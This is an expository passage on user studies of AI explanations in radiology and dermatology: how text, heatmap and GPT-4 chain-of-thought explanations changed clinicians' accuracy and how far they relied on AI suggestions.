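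The researchers told the clinicians that they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made every suggestion. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. The text generator was trained on radiology reports and wrote its explanation after receiving the classifier's prediction, as in the implicit approach.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. The rating didn't measure whether the explanation was faithful or whether the suggestion was right. For example, a text could correctly describe a cloudy area in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

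Over all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right suggestions from wrong ones:

- **Wrong suggestions:** Clinicians were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the explanation was in the more correct half, text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than no explanation did.
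- **Right suggestions with explanations in the less correct half:** Clinicians were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both.

Text made clinicians more likely to agree in both situations, much as in the invented bird example. On average, they also preferred the model with text most and the one with heatmaps least, and they estimated that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model.

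Combining text and heatmaps worked best when a right suggestion came with a more correct explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a less correct one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. This benefit remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but some of the other differences did not. A heatmap may give readers something to compare the text with. If the text describes the base of the left lung and the map highlights a shoulder, a reader has reason to be suspicious.

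In the doctoral thesis *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, Kayser (2025) writes that over-reliance on text led to more diagnostic errors in the study. This is true for cases where the system's suggestion was wrong, but agreeing more often also helped in some cases where it was right. The net effect would be worse with a system that was wrong more often.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians used a system that located features dermatologists look for. Here too, they trusted the system and their own diagnoses more than with AI support that gave no explanations, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

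### When explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a clear benefit. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI support. The other three each received a different form of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis.

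Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI support and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors recognise GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis. It counts only the first diagnosis in the list.

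| Format | GPT-4 right | Followed: diagnosis and explanation right | Followed: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Followed: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with the chain of thought than with the list. But they followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the chain of thought as with a single diagnosis, so the added reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. The chain of thought's advantage over the single diagnosis seems to have come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and from radiologists being more likely to follow a right diagnosis even when the explanation was wrong.

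When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The chain of thought still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right. The study is good evidence that this format led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that it did so by helping doctors catch errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so trusting it more would have improved their results even if they caught no more errors.

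A later study of chest imaging, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, found the same trade-off between trust and error-catching. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales led readers to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more incorrect ones. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions. This may partly explain why the non-specialists in *Fool Me Once?* relied too much on text, while the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning rejected most of its wrong diagnoses.

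But expertise can't fully account for this. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't experts in the task. They also cite a study in which maps locating lung nodules didn't improve performance.

### What a reader can check

With the implicit approach, a reader can check a sentence only against the picture. This helps when the sentence is false, as with Hendricks's boxes around bird parts. But when a true sentence accompanies a wrong prediction, checking it makes the prediction look better supported. This probably happened when wrong X-ray suggestions came with more correct explanations.

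Faithful and unfaithful sentences can be equally fluent, so readers can't tell them apart by style. These user studies show that text can persuade people when it shouldn't, but none of them compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same predictions, so they don't measure how much a more faithful text would help.

The explicit approach's readable steps give people more to check, but only if they know what a correct step looks like. Most people can check whether a box from VisProg surrounds a vehicle, but few can judge whether two patches of plumage match as ProtoTree requires. Even steps that seem clear may not reveal errors, as in the human study of Stack-NMN.

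Software could do some of this checking for the reader. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) scores the quality of vision-language models' explanations, and showing users these scores reduced over-reliance. One score, Visual Fidelity, builds on methods for testing whether captions match their pictures. Readers can use such a score to spot invented details, but an explanation that describes the picture accurately could still score high when the model's answer is wrong.
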